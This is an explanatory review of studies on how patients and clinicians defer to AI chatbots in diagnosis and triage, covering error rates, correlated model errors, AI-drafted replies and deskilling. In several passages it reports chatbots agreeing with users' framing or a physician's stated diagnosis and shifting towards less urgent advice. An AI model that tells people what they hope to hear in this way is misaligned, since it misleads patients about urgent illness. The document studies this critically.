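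### Whether newer chatbots do better

Today's models have far more medical knowledge than those Bean and colleagues tested between August and October 2024. This would not necessarily improve participants' results, because the tested models could already give nearly all of the correct answers. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, also did not predict how well real people would do.

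A chatbot needs a way to get the missing facts out of the patient, as doctors are trained to do by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that current models' shortcomings in front-line care are not due to a lack of knowledge.

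*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot does better when it interviews people. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were describing their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either the list of questions that medical students learn or questions the model chose itself.

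The researchers compared the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses with the diagnosis that 1,228 of the users said a health professional had given them. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Whether the questions came from the medical list or from the model made no significant difference. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not question the patients themselves.

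Interviewing therefore appears to reverse much of the first drop in Bean and colleagues' trial, but it may do nothing to reverse the second. Breda and colleagues measured whether the right diagnosis was on the chatbot's list, but not whether users picked it out or went to the right place for care. They also relied on users to report the diagnoses they received, and those who received one may have had clearer illnesses than those who didn't.

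Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which patients used the chatbot before an appointment while physicians followed every conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Every patient was about to see a doctor, so the study can't show what they would have done with the chatbot's answer alone.

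Evidence on how well AI judges urgency is less reassuring. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* summarises a 2026 evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions. In more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

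Part of that failure may come from the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a similar but smaller set of cases. The models chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of trials with a structured clinical prompt and in 70.1% with messages written the way patients write. The researchers also changed the models' background instructions between the two conditions, so the wording of the messages may not explain the whole difference. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. Even with patient-style messages, the models were wrong in about three trials in ten, though not all of those errors understated the danger.

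None of these studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison using current models, but two trials come close. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (Huazhong University of Science and Technology) enrolled 6,360 people, who used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and finished in July 2025. It recorded each person's first guess before they got any help, so its data could show how often people gave up a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* (Lahore University of Management Sciences) is recruiting participants for a comparison of a standard chatbot with a structured one designed to deal with incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misread advice.

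### How a patient's position differs from a clinician's

Without a clinician's training or examination findings, patients have little chance of catching an error in AI medical advice by themselves. Rereading the answer takes little effort but rarely reveals a mistake. People often use a chatbot to avoid the checks that work, such as seeing a doctor.

Patients have a strong motive to check a chatbot's advice, since they suffer the harm if it is wrong. But they don't have to justify their decisions in writing, so if they are harmed, there may be no record of what the chatbot advised or why they followed it.

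The patient also decides what to tell the model. Diagnostic software in a hospital often works from a scan, which looks the same whatever the radiologist expects to find, but a chatbot works from the patient's account. People describe the symptoms that seem important to them, and that depends on what they already think is wrong.

#### When the chatbot agrees

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI confirms or contradicts a lay person's diagnosis. The 81 participants each read eight vignettes, picked one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded recommendation, which they believed came from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the recordings so that half matched the participant's first choice and half did not.

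Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after contradiction. Whether the AI's voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But few people would change their minds after hearing that they were right, and participants switched nearly half the time when they were contradicted, which suggests they were quite open to correction. The vignettes had no medically validated right answers, so the experiment can't show whether switching helped. Most participants were also acquaintances of the researchers. The rise in confidence is the more important result, because a patient who feels sure has less reason to see a doctor.

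A chatbot's agreement with a patient is good evidence that the patient is right if the chatbot reached its answer independently. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and a chatbot that has not heard the patient's opinion is right 80% of the time. If they agree, and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. If the chatbot goes along with whatever the patient suggests, the chance is still 60%, but the patient sees the same reassuring answer.

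A chatbot's advice depends partly on how patients frame their questions. Several participants in Bean and colleagues' trial asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. In the evaluation of ChatGPT Health, some test messages mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were nothing serious. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation about twelvefold (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. A patient who hopes a pain is harmless and makes it sound harmless may therefore mistake the chatbot's agreement for an independent second opinion.

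#### Two patients

In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online, and used it for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for those uses but not for food.

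Bean and colleagues cite a happier case, which the *Independent* reported in 2023. A boy had been in chronic pain for three years, and 17 doctors had failed to find the cause. His mother copied the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which the spinal cord is abnormally attached to the tissue around it, and a neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis.

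These two cases cannot show how often chatbots help or harm patients, because only striking stories get published. But the mother gave the chatbot a specialist's description of the scan instead of her own account of the symptoms, and she took its suggestion to a surgeon who could test it.

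## What happens to oversight when patients and clinicians both defer

Many patients who use a chatbot then see a clinician, as the boy with tethered cord syndrome did. Even a poor chatbot answer does little harm if the clinician looks at the problem afresh. But the clinician may also defer to an AI, and may start from a history that the patient's chatbot has already shaped.

### One case from start to finish

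Suppose a man's calf aches and swells a few days after a long flight. He has also taken up running, so he tells a chatbot about the ache and the running but leaves out the swelling and the flight. The chatbot suggests a strained muscle, but he has a clot in a deep vein, which could break loose and lodge in his lungs. When the ache persists, he tells a doctor he has strained his calf. The doctor asks an AI tool how to treat a calf strain that is slow to heal, and passes on its advice. At home, the man asks the chatbot whether his doctor is right, and it agrees.

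| Chance to catch the error | What removes it |
|---|---|
| The man reads the chatbot's answer | He has no training, and the answer fits what he already suspected |
| He decides whether to see a doctor | A reassuring answer gives him less reason to go |
| The doctor takes a history | The man offers a diagnosis in place of his symptoms and doesn't mention the chatbot |
| The doctor consults an AI tool | The doctor's question already assumes a strain |
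| The doctor reviews the tool's answer | It matches what the doctor and the man both think |
| The man checks the doctor's advice | The chatbot gets the same incomplete story, plus the doctor's diagnosis |

The chatbot, the doctor and the doctor's AI tool all favour a strain, but all three assessments rest on the man's first account. A question about recent travel, or a look at the swollen leg, might have led to an ultrasound scan and the right diagnosis. Nobody was reckless, since a strain is a likely cause of a sore calf in a new runner, the AI tool gave suitable advice for the question it received, and the man sought a second opinion.

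### How many errors get through

Suppose that an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that patients catch 30% of its errors, and that clinicians independently catch 60%. Errors then get past both in 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 1.4% of cases. If deference cuts the catch rate to 5% for patients and 15% for clinicians, the share rises to 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 4.0%.

| | Patient catches | Clinician catches | Errors that get through, per 1,000 cases |
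|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 30% | 60% | 14 |
| Only the patient defers | 5% | 60% | 19 |
| Only the clinician defers | 30% | 15% | 30 |
| Both defer | 5% | 15% | 40 |

The clinician's deference does more damage than the patient's because the clinician is better at catching the AI's errors. A more accurate AI could make up for the lost checking, but its error rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.7% for a patient and clinician who both defer to do as well as they did when they both checked its answers.

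These catch rates are invented, and 60% may be too high for clinicians. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 vignettes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician working without AI named it only 30% to 38% of the time. In the lung trial, pathologists reading without the AI were right in 28% of the readings where the AI was wrong. If clinicians catch 35% of errors and patients still catch 30%, 23 errors per 1,000 cases get through even when nobody defers. The vignettes were probably harder than everyday cases, though, since individual physicians missed the right diagnosis about half the time.

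The calculation also assumes that every patient sees a clinician. In KFF's poll, about four in ten people who had asked AI about their physical health did not go on to see a health professional. If the same share of patients who miss an error do not go on to see a clinician, 22 errors per 1,000 go uncaught when everyone checks and 43 when everyone defers.

The most doubtful assumption is that patients and clinicians catch errors independently. If patients catch only errors the clinician would have caught anyway, their check adds nothing, and 20 errors per 1,000 get through instead of 14. Patients can also make errors harder for the clinician to catch, as the man with the sore calf did when he missed the error and then described his problem to the doctor as a strain.

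No experiment found so far measures how deference to AI by both patients and clinicians affects the final treatment decision. A researcher could test this by randomly giving some patients a chatbot and some clinicians an AI tool, planting known errors in both, and counting how many errors reach that decision. Comparing patient-clinician pairs in which both had AI with pairs in which only one did would show whether the two kinds of deference make each other worse.

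Researchers lack even simpler data on how often clinicians and AI fail on the same patients. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, know of no published count from a hospital's own cases, and propose that hospitals make one before they adopt a language model. In their worked example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases in 1,000, but in the imagined audit both are wrong in 15. Shared errors are so rare that a hospital would need a very large audit to estimate their rate reliably. Under the suggested pass mark, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

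### When two AI tools agree

The man with the sore calf might feel reassured that his chatbot and his doctor's AI tool reached the same conclusion. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake on a true-or-false claim. The same formula applies to any yes-or-no question:

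chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together. For two tools that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Chance that the answer is wrong when they agree |
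|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Agreement between two independent tools is strong evidence, because it cuts the chance of error from 5% to 0.3%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, agreement still helps, but the remaining risk is more than six times as high. At a correlation of 0.7, the second tool adds little.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five sets of true-or-false claims, some as simple as which of two numbers is larger. The errors in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.25. Asking a second model from a different family hardly helped. When the researchers judged the models by their internal signals, the correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell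 only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the signals it rose slightly. How often two models are wrong together also depends on each model's error rate, which varied a great deal from pair to pair.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer when several are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. So as AI improves, it will make fewer errors, but a second AI may catch a smaller share of them.

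In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Zöller and colleagues found that five AI models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both members of a pair were wrong. Pooling the models' diagnoses still generally did as well as the best single model or better, so a second model could help despite their shared errors. Adding one physician improved the result further, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician, because physicians made different mistakes. These physicians had not seen the models' answers. A doctor who defers to the AI doesn't contribute an independent judgment, so the patient loses much of the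 benefit of having a person involved.

These measurements probably understate the problem for a patient like the man with the sore calf. The researchers gave every model the same complete question, so they measured only the models' own mistakes. If nobody mentions the flight or the swelling, two very different models can both miss the clot.

An AI's opinion is also less independent when the person asking includes a diagnosis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked through vignettes with a version of GPT-4, which gave its diagnoses either before or after seeing theirs. The researchers later compared 29 cases of each kind. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them first, and in 3% of the cases where it had not. The researchers had told the model to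 work independently, but the physician's views still sometimes influenced it. Physicians nevertheless scored 82% with the AI's second opinion and 75% without it, so a partly independent opinion can be useful. But a patient who asks "My doctor thinks it's a strain, is that right?" should expect the AI to agree more often than the facts warrant.

### What the doctor hears

Patients can come to an appointment already believing a chatbot's mistake. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. A doctor may therefore have to find the right diagnosis and also persuade the patient that the chatbot's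 was wrong.

The physicians in the experiment kept their accuracy even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Most of the clinicians described earlier did worse, so this result suggests that doctors can still catch an AI's errors when the explanation is persuasive. However, physicians were more likely to defer if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. A patient who opens the consultation with a chatbot's diagnosis may put the doctor in the same position, although the experiment did not test AI advice relayed by a patient.

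The doctor may not know that the patient consulted an AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports interviews with 48 Chinese adults who had consulted AI about their health. Many hid this from their doctors and presented the AI's ideas as their own thoughts or as tentative questions. One worried that the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust "and then treat me differently". Those who told their doctors generally got fuller explanations. A doctor who knows that a chatbot suggested a diagnosis can ask what the patient had felt before reading the chatbot's answer. Otherwise, the doctor may take the patient's account for a direct description of the symptoms.

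### When AI drafts the doctor's reply

In some health systems, an AI drafts replies to messages patients send through an online portal, and the doctor edits and sends them. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality research, describes this as part of a wider shift in which clinicians review AI output instead of producing their own, and so become "the final filter". The agency warns that people do not always review it effectively or consistently.

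A busy doctor may send a plausible draft without spotting what is missing from it. Patients' messages are already a well-recognised burden for clinicians, especially in primary care, according to *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*. If the man with the sore calf had written to his doctor, the draft might have given clear advice on treating a strain without asking whether the leg was swollen. If the doctor failed to notice the missing question, that could be an omission error.

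Doctors seem to send few of these drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves and did not consistently save time. According to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in primary care found that drafts could add editing work.

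Frequent editing is a good sign, but it is weak evidence that doctors catch the errors that matter. Researchers commonly measured message length and how much text clinicians changed. A doctor can rewrite the greeting, shorten three paragraphs and leave a wrong dose in place. The low use of drafts may also be temporary. If drafts become more accurate and need fewer changes, doctors will have less reason to read each one closely.

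Recipients may not notice whether AI or a doctor wrote a reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small simulation in which health professionals judged 20 replies to patients. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only half of the doctors'.

Clinicians can catch errors effectively when they know independently what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions were particularly hard to spot, and in simulations of AI-written notes, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said, whereas a doctor who reviews a reply to a patient's message may have no memory of a conversation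 to compare it with.

### When the patient checks the doctor against an AI

Patients may keep using AI after seeing a doctor. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied patients who used language models over the course of their care, and they envisage future models as a constant go-between for patients and clinicians. A patient who checks a doctor's advice with AI might catch a mistake, but this could also reward doctors for agreeing with the AI.

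*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's second opinion affects people's view of a doctor. According to Penn State's account of the study (Tutella, 2026, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*), 135 American adults discussed everyday stress in a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", an AI playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, would suit them. They could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

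When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who saw Dr. Alex as human-like. The effect of disagreement on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

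Dr. Alex recommended the same therapy whether or not CareBot agreed, so the doctor's advice was no better in one group than in the other. If real patients react the same way, a doctor who is right to overrule an AI may lose credibility by doing so openly, which gives doctors another reason to defer. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data come mostly from white, Western patients. They also suggest mentioning only that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. That may protect the doctor's standing, but it makes it harder for the patient to learn of the disagreement.

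The experiment is only indirect evidence about real consultations, because no human doctor took part, the sessions concerned everyday stress rather than a dangerous illness, and participants had no long relationship with Dr. Alex. However, reports from practice are consistent with its findings. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists described patients who compared their advice with a chatbot's or asked for drugs it had recommended. Agreement between psychiatrist and chatbot sometimes strengthened patients' trust, while disagreement sometimes weakened the psychiatrist's authority or the patient's willingness to follow the treatment.

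A chatbot's agreement with the doctor, like a patient's, is reassuring only if they reached their diagnoses independently. But the patient may have told the chatbot the doctor's diagnosis, and the doctor may have taken that diagnosis from a similar AI.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

To catch an AI's error, a clinician also needs to be able to work without the AI, and routine use might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous.

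*Augmentation or erosion* reports that researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, and most found fewer adenomas than before.

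If clinicians' ability to catch an AI's errors fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, the catch rate in the earlier calculation would drop from 60% to 47%. Missed errors would rise from 14 to 18 per 1,000 cases, even if clinicians checked as carefully as ever.

But the Polish study cannot show that AI caused the decline, because it did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random. The doctors were busier after the clinics introduced AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may also have differed between the two periods. More than half of the later procedures used AI, and if doctors tended to choose it for patients likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

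A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
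|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for factors such as patients' age. The Polish counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.73. The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss of that size unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller loss is still possible.

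The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would still persist in a hospital that uses AI every day, where doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much and may have lost little skill as a result.

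Other evidence suggests that doctors may learn from using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although they may have improved with practice over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. All of these studies concern spotting growths on a screen, so they reveal little about whether doctors who use language models become worse at working out a diagnosis.

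### When patients catch the doctor's mistakes

The calculation above counts only the AI's errors, but clinicians also make mistakes without AI. Suppose they are wrong in 10% of cases, and questions from patients who consult a chatbot correct one in four of these mistakes. That would prevent 25 errors per 1,000 cases, almost as many as the 26 that deference added. Nobody has measured how often patients who use AI correct their doctors, so the true benefit could be much larger or smaller.

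Some evidence suggests that AI helps patients take part in their care. The researchers who interviewed the 48 Chinese adults also surveyed 546 people who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the past six months. Those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported participating more actively in consultations (a correlation of 0.61) and trusting doctors more (0.49). In the interviews, people described arriving with a list of questions and using AI afterwards to understand what the doctor had told them. One patient impressed a Korean psychiatrist by summarising conversations with an AI and asking for the psychiatrist's opinion on them, which made good use of a short appointment.

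The survey cannot show that AI caused any of this. People who rate one thing highly often rate others highly too, and someone who is already confident with doctors may also get more out of a chatbot. The AI consultation and the medical visit did not have to concern the same illness. Greater trust is also not always a benefit. Agreement between the AI and the doctor accounted for part of the link between AI and trust, and such agreement raises trust whether or not they are both right.

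In some of the interviews, a patient's use of AI did change their care. One person had a sudden flare-up of gum disease at night and learned from an AI that cleaning the area with fluid might relieve the pain. The next day a dentist recommended taking the tooth out. The patient was afraid of losing it and asked about cleaning first. The dentist agreed that cleaning could help and did it. The patient got a treatment they preferred, and a professional judged whether it was suitable, though the dentist's original advice was not necessarily a mistake.

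Another patient had a radiating pain, and an AI suggested it might be shingles, a viral infection that usually causes a rash. The patient had no rash, and the first doctor recommended a breast examination. There turned out to be nothing wrong with the breast, and a second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain. The patient trusted the first doctor less after this. But the doctor may still have been right to recommend the examination, since it could have found a more serious disease that the AI's suggestion did not rule out.

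## How explanations, timing, warnings and training change deference

Hospitals and software designers have several ways to make people check an AI more carefully. The AI can explain its answers, or the software can hide them until the user has made a judgment. Designers can mark doubtful answers, and hospitals can train the users or hold them responsible for mistakes. These measures may stop people from following wrong advice, but they may also make people reject right advice. If all errors do equal harm, a safeguard improves decisions when:

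rise in the share of right answers kept × cases where only the person is right > fall in the share of right advice taken up × cases where only the AI is right

In the earlier example, only the doctor is right on 4 questions in 100 and only the AI is right on 19. If a safeguard makes the doctor accept the AI's correct advice 10 percentage points less often, 1.9 right answers are lost per 100 questions. To make up for this, the doctor would have to keep their own answer 48 percentage points more often when only they are right. A safeguard that makes people more suspicious of everything an accurate AI produces will therefore usually do harm, so it has to make them more suspicious of the wrong answers in particular.

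### Explanations for lay people

Explanations might reduce deference, because someone who sees the AI's reasons may notice when they are bad. But explanations can also make people trust the AI more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in an AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full details of the skin-disease experiment described earlier, in which explanations misled lay people but apparently not physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the first part, 623 lay people read a tutorial on recognising melanoma, practised on two examples, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of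 each person's 12 photographs.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. The first gave only a diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The second added a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, and the third added similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth added a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

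| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Neither the gain nor the loss alone was statistically significantly different from that with the plain version. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 11 points wider with written explanations (95% confidence interval 1 to 22), which supports the conclusion that they made people defer more.

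On average, this extra deference improved accuracy. Compared with the plain version, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they help on average as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Across all four versions, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time.

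However, the gain in average accuracy came almost entirely from harmless moles, where people's accuracy rose by 11 points with the AI's help. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore mainly spared people needless worry and did little to help them find cancer.

A separate model made the diagnoses, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V to give reasons for each one, whether or not it was right. When the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation included "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was a plausible reading of the photograph, since harmless moles can be uneven too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident. Explanations that also gave the evidence against the diagnosis might have misled fewer people,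 but the experiment did not test them.

Lay people also did not seem to judge the quality of the AI's reasons. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people still gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from heat maps. The written explanations helped in those cases, but the result suggests that people were responding more to fluent prose than to sound reasoning.

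### Whether physicians resist wrong advice better

The second part of the experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They looked at photographs of 12 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, choosing from hundreds of diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. With its help, the physicians' first choice was right in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in about 60%, up from 16%.

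When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the physicians' first choice hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors. They argue that lay people use an explanation to form an opinion, while physicians compare it with what they already know.

But physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If they were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong, copying every wrong answer would have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, compared with about 70 for the lay people. About half the physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. Together, they would therefore have given only about 20 correct first diagnoses on those photographs that wrong advice could change. As in the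 lung trial, the accuracy figures also don't count switches from one wrong diagnosis to another.

A comparison with medical students partly answers this objection. The researchers gave the same task to 320 students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The task could therefore reveal deference, and the physicians showed less of it. After adjustment for other differences, physicians were also about 7 percentage points less likely than students to be "deferential participants", defined as those whose only right final answers came on photographs where the AI was right.

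This definition mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of misjudging every photograph the AI got wrong, and could then be counted as deferential. Students who knew less than the physicians would be counted as deferential more often even if they deferred no more.

The same problem weakens another of the study's conclusions. Deferential lay people had an accuracy of 65.8% before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says the people who could gain most from AI are often the most easily misled by it. But the researchers classified people partly by whether they got wrong the two photographs that the AI had misjudged, and those photographs also count towards people's accuracy before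 the advice. The whole difference would appear if the deferential group had been 40 percentage points less accurate on these two photographs and equally accurate on the other ten.

The physicians' results are therefore weak evidence that medical training protects people from wrong AI advice. They do not outweigh the mammography experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

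The physicians gained most from the plain version of the AI (25.8 points) and least from the version with written explanations (17.7 points), the reverse of the order among lay people. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, although Zewe reports without qualification that clinicians did best without an explanation. Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), so they may have had a better idea of which cases needed a second opinion.

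### Which explanations help specialists

Different kinds of written explanation can have different effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

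| Form of advice | AI's accuracy | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step arguments was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the ranked list fits this, but the comparison with the short answer does not, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument as with the short answer. The argument more clearly increased how often they accepted right diagnoses.

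Step-by-step advice was also right on one more case than the short answers. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the AI's correctness, but it was no longer significant in an analysis limited to cases where all versions were right or all were wrong. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the form of advice could matter most.

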